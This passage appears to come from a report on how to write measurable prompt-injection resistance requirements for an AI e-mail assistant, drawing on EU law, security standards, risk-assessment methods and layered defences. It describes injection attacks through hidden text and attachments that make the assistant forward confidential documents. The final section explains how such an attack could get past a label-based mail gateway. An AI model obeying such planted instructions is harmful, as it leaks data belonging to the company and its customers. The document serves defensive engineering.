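The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either standalone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or parts of products that EU law already regulates. An assistant that reads a company's ordinary mail probably isn't high-risk, although one that sorts job applications could be.

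Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The article sets no attack success rate above which a system stops counting as resilient.

Two other articles come closer to requiring a failure rate. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A buyer of a high-risk system can therefore ask to see a threshold and a result. But the provider chooses the threshold, and neither article specifies a confidence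 level or the attacks to test.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

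Those standards matter because, according to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has since 1985 contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. EN 304 223 therefore gives no presumption of compliance with Article 15, even though ETSI intends it to support the Act.

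prEN 18282 is the standard meant to fill in the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and listed 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), starts from the position that AI-specific risks "cannot be fully eliminated" and offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. It also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal.

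Much of its structure resembles the company's clause. Its adversarial testing section has headings for identifying the relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker knows. It defines a configuration as including the model's parameters, system prompts and execution settings, and the company could copy that definition into its Annex C. If a suitable technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

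A threshold would belong in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". That clause is less than a page long and has to cover every kind of high-risk system, from exam grading to border control, so it is unlikely to set a single failure rate. The company should check the published wording, because CEN and CENELEC can still change the draft.

### Known vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as smart locks, routers, browsers and operating systems, along with cloud services that support a product's functions. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. One of them requires manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment, to ensure that the products they sell have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions.

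The rule suits conventional software. A programmer who learns that a browser mishandles a certain image file can remove the vulnerability by correcting the code. But suppose the assistant's supplier finds in its own tests that hidden text causes a leak 1% of the time. The supplier now knows of the weakness, and anyone with an e-mail account can exploit it. Read literally, the rule would bar the sale of the assistant and any other product in which a language model acts on text from strangers. It would also give suppliers a reason not to test, since a supplier that never runs the test has no *known* vulnerability.

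A narrower reading would separate repeatable failures from random ones. If one e-mail makes the assistant leak every time, the supplier can reproduce the fault, work on it and check that the e-mail no longer causes a leak, much as with an ordinary bug. A 1% chance of failure spread evenly over thousands of e-mails has no single fault behind it and fits better in the risk assessment. The Act doesn't make this distinction, so a manufacturer that relies on the distinction takes a legal risk. The distinction also isn't always clear in practice, because a supplier that blocks one successful e-mail may leave many slightly different ones that still work.

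Standards may eventually help. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that this standard came out on 18 November 2026. It covers generic principles for managing cybersecurity over a product's life. More than 30 standards are in development, including detailed ones for individual product types.

### Catalogues, guidance and lists of risks

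NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, leaves many values for its users to fill in. For instance, the control on failed sign-ins requires a limit on consecutive failures but leaves the number blank. Another control leaves blank the quality requirements for biometric mechanisms. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that select and adapt these controls for AI systems, including single agents like the e-mail assistant. A blank for the attack success rate would fit this format well, but the company would still have to choose the rate.

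ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC cited it in May 2026. It offers only guidance, so a supplier could ignore all of it without breaking a requirement.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free material on software security, has a Top 10 of risks for language model applications. The 2025 edition put prompt injection first. The list can help the company decide which attack classes to include in Annex A, but it doesn't set a limit on any of them. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard contains requirements, each worded as something for a tester to verify. That yes-or-no form works for checking whether an application encrypts its connections, but for prompt injection the company would have to put the rate inside the statement, for example "verify that the probability of a leak per trial is at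 most p*".

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Position on imperfect components | Failure rate, test method or confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 (successor to TS 104 223) | Published December 2025 | Systems must "withstand" attacks, but some risk remains | None in its provisions on design and testing |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | "Appropriate" cybersecurity and resilience | None; Article 9 has providers choose test thresholds |
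| prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication listed for January 2027 | Risks "cannot be fully eliminated" | Has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria, which may change |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties apply from 11 December 2027 | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | No failure rate |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Current; NIST proposed AI overlays in August 2025 | Controls with blanks for local values | The organisation supplies the values |
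| ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft in May 2026 | Guidance on threats | No binding requirement |

### Why certification needs claims that can be listed

Common Criteria has been used for decades to certify the security of products, and its certificates determine which products US agencies may buy for national security systems. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the result. *SoK* (Patel, October 2026), a study by a former evaluator, examines how such evaluations go wrong. One of the open problems it lists is that nobody knows what a security requirement for a classifier should state or how to test whether a classifier meets it.

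The difficulty comes from how vendors make claims under the scheme. Before an evaluation, the vendor writes a document listing what the product does. For example, the vendor might claim that a network device supports twelve cipher suites, which are combinations of methods for encrypting a connection. The evaluator offers the device one suite at a time and checks which ones it accepts. If it accepts only nine, three claims are false, and the vendor has to correct the document or the device.

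Splitting the claims up in this way lets people who did not test the product rely on the verdict. A government buying a router cannot take it apart, and the officials who review the laboratory's work were not there for the tests. They can check a recorded answer to a narrow question, such as whether the device refused a particular forged certificate, but an evaluator's opinion that the device seemed secure would be little use to them. Under the US version of the scheme, every product in a category must also meet the same list of requirements, so their certificates can be compared.

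A machine-learned component has no such list. As Patel explains, its behaviour is a learned function, its version changes whenever its weights do, and testers discover its typical failures rather than reading them in a specification. The e-mail assistant has no table of which messages it will obey and which it will ignore, so an evaluator can't check it entry by entry.

Patel's hands-on experience comes from network and server products at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the discussion of machine learning is based on the structure of the scheme, not on any failed AI evaluation. Common Criteria has also already answered part of the question. The model sentence in its biometric module shows that a requirement in this scheme can contain a probability, but it covers only casual attackers. The question is still open for a classifier facing a skilled attacker.

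The company's clause suggests one way to restore a list, which is to make each entry an attack class with a threshold and a test. An evaluator can run the hidden-text attacks, count the leaks and record a pass or a fail, then do the same for instructions in attachments. But the evaluator can't finish the list, because somebody may invent a new class next month. Common Criteria has a similar gap in its search for unknown flaws in ordinary products. According to Patel, the scheme can specify that search only as a process, and its depth depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

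Testing entries one at a time also misses combinations. Patel notes that evaluators switch on each setting alone, so nobody checks how two of them interact. An assistant might resist hidden text and messages that imitate a colleague, yet give in to an e-mail that combines the two. The company could make such combinations a separate class in Annex A.

Patel also observes that most security tests check that something does not happen, and that a refusal counts only if it happens for the right reason. A device that rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error has not passed. Under the company's clause, however, a run that ends in an error counts as a trial without a failure. If a fifth of the hostile attachments never open, the assistant gets credit for resisting text it never read, and a true leak rate of 5% appears as 4%. The company should have testers record whether the assistant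 read the hostile text and report separately the runs in which it did not.

A certificate applies to one version in one configuration. According to Patel, this forces customers to choose when the vendor releases a security patch. They can install the patch and leave the certified version behind, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. A supplier of hosted models may make this choice for them by replacing the model. Patel also asks whether certificates could carry more than the word "certified", such as graded results or a machine-readable configuration, and whether buyers would read the extra detail. A tested failure rate for each attack class would be an obvious addition.

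### Should a standard contain a number?

A standard that regulates only the process has a good chance of staying useful, because an instruction to test against current attacks does not go out of date the way a limit on attack success rates does. The listed publication date of prEN 18282 is more than three and a half years after the Commission requested AI standards, and attack success rates have changed greatly in less time. Reported rates for browser agents fell from 11.2% in August 2025 to zero in one 2026 test, although the tests differed. A 10% limit written in 2023 would probably have been unachievable for many products at first and too lax for the best ones three years later.

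Numerical limits can also look more exact than they are, because the measured rate depends on the attacks used. Under a standard that capped attack success at 15%, the agent that CAISI tested would have passed with the old attacks (11%) and failed with the new ones (81%). The standards body could fix the set of attacks, but then suppliers could train their models on that set and lower the measured rate without making the product much safer. A single limit would also have to suit different systems. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable in an assistant that drafts replies for an employee to check, but far too high in one that can send files by itself.

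The main argument for a numerical limit is that, without one, nobody can show that a product fails the requirement. Suppose one supplier's assistant leaks data in 1 out of 1,000 attacks and another's leaks in 200 out of 1,000. Both suppliers have modelled the threats, hired independent testers and documented the remaining risk. An auditor can catch a supplier that skipped a step, but has no grounds for rejecting the second assistant if its operator declares the risk tolerable. If the leaked document is a customer's contract, the customer bears much of the loss despite having had no say in the operator's "risk tolerance".

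Experience with Common Criteria gives this argument some support. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories, and Patel argues that commercial pressure affects the depth of an analysis where that depth is discretionary. In one well-known case, researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device by making a hole in its casing and attaching a paperclip to the internal wiring. Precise requirements don't guarantee security either. The scheme's rules for cryptography are its most exact and specify algorithms and key sizes, yet chips certified at high assurance levels had a serious weakness, called ROCA, in how they generated keys.

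The two sides are easier to reconcile than they look, because a standard can require a numerical threshold without setting its value. It could require the supplier to state the attack classes, the threshold for each, the attempt budget and the confidence level before testing, and to publish the results afterward. This rule would remain usable as technology changed, and an auditor could still find that a product had missed its stated threshold. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires part of this, namely that thresholds be set in advance. A supplier could choose a threshold of 50%, but buyers would see the figure and could compare it with a competitor's. It is safer if someone who bears the losses, or a regulator acting for them, sets the threshold.

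The company can cite EN 304 223 in its contract for threat modelling, logging and disclosure, and keep its own clause for the failure rate. The contract should also state that conformity with the standard is not evidence that the assistant meets p*. Otherwise, a supplier whose assistant had failed the test could cite the word "withstand" and a complete set of documents to argue that it had done what the industry requires.

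## Choosing the acceptable failure probability

The company's clause still needs a value for p*. Designers of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft set similar limits using probabilistic safety assessment, also known as probabilistic risk assessment. They specify a loss, decide how often they could tolerate it, and work back through the events that lead to it to set a limit for each component. Engineers developed the method for accidental failures of equipment such as pumps and valves. Risk analysts disagree about how much of it still works when an intelligent opponent is trying to cause the loss.

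### From a tolerable loss to a component's limit

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that would start a fatal fire if it overflowed. The owner decides to tolerate one such fire in 20,000 years on average. Even at that rate, a firm with 200 such tanks would expect a fire every century.

An event tree starts from a triggering event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Here the tank's level controller sticks about once in ten years. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to respond one time in ten. The last safeguard, an automatic shut-off valve, therefore has to act about once in 100 years. To keep fires down to one in 20,000 years, it may fail on at most 1 in 200 of those occasions, a limit the engineer can calculate without knowing anything about valves.

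A fault tree runs in the other direction, with the analyst starting from the loss, listing what could cause it, and then listing what could cause each of those events. Where any one cause is enough, the tree has an OR gate, and the frequencies of rare causes add up. Where several things must go wrong together, it has an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if they fail independently. A confidential document can leave the company because an employee misaddresses a message, a thief takes a laptop, or a hostile e-mail gets the assistant to send it. These causes meet at an OR gate, so their total frequency must stay within what the company tolerates. If it tolerates one leak every two years from all causes, it might allot a fifth of that, or 0.1 leaks a year, to hostile e-mail.

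The division can be rough. Aviation's best-known limit allows each possible catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, at most once in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). According to official guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore gave all such failures together an allowance of one in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance.

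IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels have two scales, one for safeguards that have to act no more than once a year and one for those that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Acts at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
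| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The tank's valve, at 1 failure in 200 demands, needs SIL 2. The strictest hourly band reaches the same 10^-9 as aviation.

### The limit for the e-mail system

Suppose a typical leak, as the clause defines it, costs the company $200,000 in legal fees, compensation and lost business, and the company is willing to lose an average of $20,000 a year to leaks. It can then tolerate an average of 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years. The first leak could still come early. The chance of at least one is about 10% in any single year and 39% over five years.

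The company plans for 1,000 hostile e-mails a year. The highest tolerable failure rate is therefore

0.1 leaks per year ÷ 1,000 hostile e-mails per year = 0.0001 leaks per hostile e-mail

so the system may fail on at most 1 in 10,000. That limit covers the assistant and everything around it, and the assistant's own p* can be looser if other layers catch some of its failures. It probably has to be. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, which is 470 times the limit.

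The figure is consistent with the attempt budget in the clause. An attacker who uses all 100 tries has about a 1% chance of getting a document, and 1,000 e-mails a year amount to ten such attackers. The calculation holds even if the failures aren't independent, because averages add either way. But it doesn't hold if an attacker finds an e-mail that works and keeps sending it.

The result depends heavily on the number of attacks:

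| Hostile e-mails per year | Highest tolerable failure rate | Leaks per year if the rate stays at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

If attackers send 100,000 e-mails instead of 1,000, a system that exactly met its limit will leak ten documents a year, at a cost of $2 million, even though the system itself hasn't changed. The company should therefore record the assumed volume next to p* so that someone notices when the assumption stops being true.

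Units matter as much as volume when comparing this limit with those in other industries. On the per-demand scale of IEC 61508, 1 in 10,000 is at the strict end of SIL 3. But the assistant faces nearly three hostile e-mails a day, too many for that scale, so the hourly one applies. A rate of 0.1 leaks a year is about 1.1 × 10^-5 an hour, slightly too frequent even for SIL 1. A supplier who advertised "SIL 3 performance" would be using the wrong scale.

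### The attacker chooses how often to attack

The planning figure of 1,000 attacks might come from last year's logs, which contain only the attacks that somebody noticed and reflect what attackers believed about last year's system. A company that accepts a higher failure rate because attacks are rare may attract more of them, since each attempt becomes more profitable. Suppose sending an e-mail costs a tenth of a cent and a stolen document is worth $1,000. If 1 in 10,000 e-mails succeeds, each one earns an average of ten cents, a hundred times its cost, so the attacker has a strong incentive to send more. If only 1 in a million succeeds, the attacker just breaks even.

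The company's budget multiplied the number of attacks by the fraction that succeed and the average loss from each success. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a similar product to estimate terrorism risk, with the probability of an attack as the first term. Defenders of this approach saw "no fundamental difference" between estimating that probability and estimating the chance of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that there is a fundamental difference.

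Some of Brown and Cox's examples concern attackers who learn the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they seem too hard, and choose the third. Publishing the ranking would then have made it inaccurate. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might choose whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed. The ranking would then turn out to be correct only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have done just as well. Suppliers who published a failure rate for each attack class would also be showing attackers where to start. But Brown and Cox see a possible benefit in disclosure, because credible evidence of strong defences can deter attackers.

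Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. A conventional analysis would assume that the attacker will choose B and put all the protection there. That saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for splitting the protection. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance of learning that it won't and switching to A, which is unprotected. Protecting only B still saves an expected 540,000 lives, but splitting the protection now saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the analysis didn't account for what the attacker might learn before choosing.

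Past data can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented this record of earlier attacks:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as easy as A for both groups, and A looks dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. Pushing attackers towards B would roughly double each group's success rate. The company could make the same mistake with its mail logs if skilled attackers favoured attachments while amateurs used hidden text.

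When a critic suggested that intelligence analysts could take the terrorists' knowledge into account, Brown and Cox replied that this may be "worse than useless" if the attacker knows things the analysts do not.

### What the National Academies concluded

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The assessment used an event tree in which experts supplied a probability for each of the terrorists' decisions, as if those decisions were equipment failures. The committee concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also found mathematical mistakes and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems.

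Two years later, another committee examined the department's methods more broadly in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It explained that threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on each other, so analysts can't simply multiply them. Attackers look for targets where vulnerability and potential damage are both high, and they shift to other targets when a defender strengthens one. Ignoring this shift overstates the value of the defence, while ignoring deterrence understates it. The committee found none of the department's methods yet adequate for supporting decisions, except those for natural disasters.

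The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011) advised against using probabilistic risk assessment "at this time" to design security for sites that hold nuclear weapons. It found no comprehensive basis for listing the strategies an adversary might use or for estimating their chances of success, which is also a problem for anyone writing a failure rate into a requirement. It still recommended some of the method's tools for understanding weaknesses.

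The objection about chances of success is weaker for an e-mail assistant, because testers can attack a copy of it a thousand times in a day to measure how often attacks succeed, which is impossible with a weapons site. The other objection applies in full, since the assistant's attackers also invent new strategies and respond to defences.

A more recent committee took a milder view in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). It doubted that estimates of the overall risk were much use for policy, but thought risk analysis valuable for many smaller questions, such as the probability that a particular model of detector at a border crossing will detect a specific level of radiation. An assistant's failure rate against a stated attack class is a similarly narrow question.

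### Requirements that do not forecast attacks

A requirement can limit the probability of failure *given* that an attack arrives. Item 5 of the company's clause does this by counting leaks per hostile e-mail. The company uses the forecast of 1,000 e-mails to help choose p*, but not to judge whether the assistant meets it. The 2010 committee reported that some experts accept traditional methods on similar terms, when the attack scenario is narrow enough.

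Brown and Cox object that even this conditional probability depends on how the attacker behaves. An attacker who waits for a day when success is nearly certain will succeed in a larger share of attacks than an impatient one, but will attack less often. A patient attacker could, for example, rehearse against a private copy of the assistant and send only the e-mails that worked. The phrase "given an attack" is therefore too vague without a description of the attacker, like the one in item 4 of the clause, and the testers must be as patient as that attacker.

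Nuclear regulators write down such a description and call it a design-basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines this as the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system must protect against. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012), it covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, with the details classified. Plant owners must be able to defeat such a group "with high assurance", according to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The commission does not ask them how likely such a group is to attack.

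A design-basis threat replaces a forecast of attacks with a decision about which attacks to defend against, and that decision leaves some out. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that one revision covered attackers who are willing to die and who come by land, by water or over the internet, but not attacks from the air. A plant can therefore meet the requirement in full without a tested defence against aircraft. The commission reviews the threat regularly for this reason. Items 3 and 4 of the company's clause are in effect a design-basis threat, with listed attack classes, a skilled attacker and a budget of 100 tries. They go further than the public nuclear rule in one respect, because p* and the confidence level quantify "high assurance".

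Game-theoretic models take the attacker's reactions into the calculation. The National Academies published one in the 2008 review, from a team that included Gerald Brown, later co-author of the critique with Cox. It has three steps. The defender chooses defences d, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack a, and the defender then limits the harm with whatever response m those defences allow. The defender looks for the choice that gives

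min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

In the review's example, a defence might be a stockpile of anthrax vaccine, which the defender can distribute after an attack only if it bought the vaccine beforehand. The calculation determines the attacker's choice, as the committee wanted, so nobody has to guess it.

The same reasoning changes how the company should compare products. Suppose 900 of last year's hostile e-mails used hidden text and 100 used attachments. Product X fails on 1 in 50,000 of the hidden-text e-mails and 1 in 2,000 of the e-mails with attachments. Product Y fails on 1 in 10,000 of both. With last year's mixture, X would leak 0.068 documents a year and Y would leak 0.1. But if the attackers all moved to attachments, X would leak 0.5 a year and Y would still leak 0.1, so the company should choose Y.

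These models also have weaknesses. The 2010 committee noted that fully game-theoretic methods could not yet handle problems of realistic complexity, and that their assumptions about attackers were open to question. A worst-case calculation also needs a limit on the attacker's resources. Without one, the worst case is an infinite number of hostile e-mails, and no failure rate above zero is low enough. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over an "uncertainty set", a range of possibilities consistent with what the defender knows. If the company knows only that it will receive between 1,000 and 100,000 hostile e-mails a year, this approach gives a maximum failure rate of 1 in a million. The company might find it cheaper to cap the number of outside e-mails that the assistant processes, because attackers cannot exceed the cap however motivated they are.

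### Applying the method to AI

Researchers have recently begun to use these tools on AI systems. The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues described in 2026 works much like a small fault tree, with uncertain classifiers feeding an OR gate. But someone still has to decide what probability of a violation is too high.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certification process. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the input domain, ε, over which that limit must hold. Engineers then use a statistical estimator called RoMA to compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate in that domain. The system receives a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ, and anyone can confirm or overturn the result by repeating the test with the same δ and ε.

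Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, whose camera has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. They borrow aviation's 10^-9 per hour, although no test of practical size could confirm so low a rate directly, and divide it among the conditions:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here εᵢ is one condition and ωᵢ is how often the car meets it. If the lens is scratched during 1% of driving hours, the failure rate in that condition is multiplied by 0.01. The example is theoretical and uses no measured failure rates. It also doesn't convert the hourly allowance to a limit per image, although the estimator works on individual images. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if one misread image counted as a failure, the limit would be about 10^-14 per image. The actual conversion depends on how many misread images in a row it takes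 to fail to detect a pedestrian.

Levy and Perl's estimator treats failures as random natural events, and they make no claim about malicious exploits. An engineer can estimate the weight ωᵢ for glare from weather and traffic records because glare occurs regardless of how well a car handles it. For hostile e-mail, ωᵢ would be the share of attacks in each class, and the attacker could put 100% of attacks in the class the component handles worst. A requirement that covers attacks would therefore have to replace the weighted sum with a separate limit for each class, as in item 5 of the company's clause. The authority would also have to describe an attacker, not just a range of inputs, which would make the requirement a design-basis threat with a specified failure rate.

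### Who should set the number?

Levy and Perl argue that developers should not choose δ, because it is a judgement about how much harm society will accept. They compare it to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility. They want public deliberation on acceptable rates for high-risk AI, followed by technical standards from bodies such as ISO. They admit that AI often lacks the accident record that other industries could draw on. They credit aviation's 10^-9 to decades of expert deliberation, but its derivation uses an arbitrary figure of a hundred failures, which suggests that a useful limit can begin as a rough convention. The 2011 National Research Council committee similarly held that, for nuclear weapons sites, analysis can inform the decision about how much risk to accept, but the decision belongs to the government and rests on considerations that are not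 technical.

Even when a public authority decides the acceptable risk, the decision can be reopened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule of June 2026, would replace many prescriptive security rules for US nuclear plants with performance-based ones. The commission expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and fatigue, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years while keeping "reasonable assurance" of security. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed responders. The proposal was apparently still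 pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same presidential order. Both sides can read the proposed text and argue about it in public, which is harder when a supplier chooses the acceptable risk privately.

A single official failure rate would be a poor choice for e-mail assistants. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one leak every ten years at a company that receives 1,000 hostile e-mails a year, but ten leaks a year at a company that receives 100,000. An authority could instead describe the attacker and set a tolerable frequency of leaks. Each company would then calculate its acceptable failure probability, p*, from the number of hostile e-mails it receives.

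No authority has done this yet, so the company has to choose for itself, and it should count losses that fall on other people. Suppose half the documents at risk belong to customers, and a leak of one would cost its owner $300,000 that the company would never have to repay. Counting those losses raises the average cost of a leak from $200,000 to $350,000. The same budget of $20,000 a year then allows about 0.057 leaks a year, so the acceptable failure probability falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,500.

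The supplier's role is to say what failure rate it can achieve. If no supplier can meet the limit, the company would do better to reduce the loss from a leak than to raise the tolerable frequency until a supplier passes. It could do this by not giving the assistant access to customers' contracts and other sensitive files. If the worst possible leak would cost $20,000, the company could tolerate one leak a year, and a system that fails on 1 in 1,000 hostile e-mails would be good enough.

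## Designing the system so that it tolerates component failures

The company's budget for losses allows the e-mail system to leak a document on at most 1 in 10,000 hostile e-mails. Suppose the best available assistant fails on 1 in 100. The company can still use that assistant if other measures make each failure less harmful, give attackers fewer tries, or catch the assistant's mistakes. If these measures together can't close the hundredfold gap, the company should not let the assistant forward documents.

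### Smaller losses and fewer tries

Permissions are usually the easiest thing to change. If the assistant can send files only to a fixed list of customers, auditors and law firms, a hostile e-mail can still cause a leak, but only to somebody the company already deals with. If that lowers the average cost of a leak to $20,000, the limit loosens to 1 in 1,000, as calculated earlier. But an employee who needs to send a file to a new client has to do it by hand.

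Cutting the number of tries is harder. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a budget of 0.1 leaks a year allows only ten hostile e-mails a year, and the company expects 1,000. It can't refuse mail, but it can switch off the forwarding tool whenever the assistant opens a message from an address that no employee has ever written to. If 950 of the 1,000 hostile e-mails come from such addresses, the other 50 still cause 0.5 leaks a year, five times the budget. Attackers who notice the restriction will also start writing from hijacked customer accounts.

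The assistant could instead prepare each forward and wait for an employee to approve it. The employee then becomes a safeguard with a failure rate of their own. If employees approve one hostile forward in ten, the system fails on 1 in 1,000 hostile e-mails, which is still ten times too often. People also read less carefully when prompts are frequent, a problem Solko-Breslin and colleagues call approval fatigue. Removing the forwarding tool avoids this, but the company loses the feature it wanted to buy.

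### Two layers that each fail 1 time in 100

Suppose the company's mail gateway applies a fixed rule that no document labelled "confidential" may leave. The rule checks only the label, so no wording in a hostile e-mail can change whether a document is blocked. The NCSC post recommends deterministic safeguards of this kind. However, employees have labelled only 99% of the confidential documents, and the rule does not block the remaining 1%.

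A leak now requires the assistant to send a confidential document and that document to be one of the unlabelled 1%. If these events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

The company could then set p* at 1 in 100 in item 5 of its clause, which measures the assistant with the mail filter off, and the whole system would meet its limit. A p* of 1 in 100 is also much easier to test.

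Designers of perimeter security use the same arithmetic. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a since-replaced US military guide to intrusion sensors, combines a fence sensor with a buried cable. Each detects 95% of intruders, and either can raise the alarm. The chance that both miss is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, in what the guide calls "an academic case study". Requiring both sensors to react before the alarm sounds reduces false alarms, but an intruder then has to evade only one of them, and detection falls to about 90% if the sensors are independent. According to the current edition, *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), most sensors that combine infrared and microwave detection leave the factory with this "and" setting, and they are not suitable as a site's primary sensor.

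E-mail safeguards have the same trade-off. If the assistant wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate requests and the gateway blocks another 3%, employees lose 6% of them, which exceeds a 5% limit even though each layer meets it on its own.

Multiplication gives the wrong answer when both layers tend to miss the same things. An intruder who crosses on a raised plank, touching neither the fence nor the ground, might get past both sensors. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the only safe upper limit is the failure rate of the more reliable layer:

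P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Solko-Breslin and colleagues illustrate this limit with a tool that removes personal data from files. If the tool misses a name on the first run, it will miss the same name on the second, so an agent that runs it twice still has a failure rate of p rather than p².

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact value for two layers that receive the same input:

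P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. Testing each layer separately gives p₁ and p₂ but not ρ, and when failures are rare, even a small ρ can greatly increase the joint failure rate. If each layer fails 1 time in 100, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

### An attacker who asks for unlabelled documents

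Only 1% of the company's confidential documents are unlabelled, but an attacker can target them. A hidden instruction could tell the assistant to send this week's drafts and meeting notes, which nobody has labelled yet. The gateway then lets through everything the assistant sends, so the system fails whenever the assistant does, on 1 in 100 hostile e-mails. With 1,000 hostile e-mails a year, the expected number of leaks rises from 0.1 to 10, and the expected loss from $20,000 to $2 million. Testing the two layers separately would not reveal the problem, because the assistant still fails at its permitted rate and 99% of confidential documents still have labels.

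The attacker could also ask the assistant to copy the text of a labelled document into a reply. The reply has no label, so the gateway lets it through.

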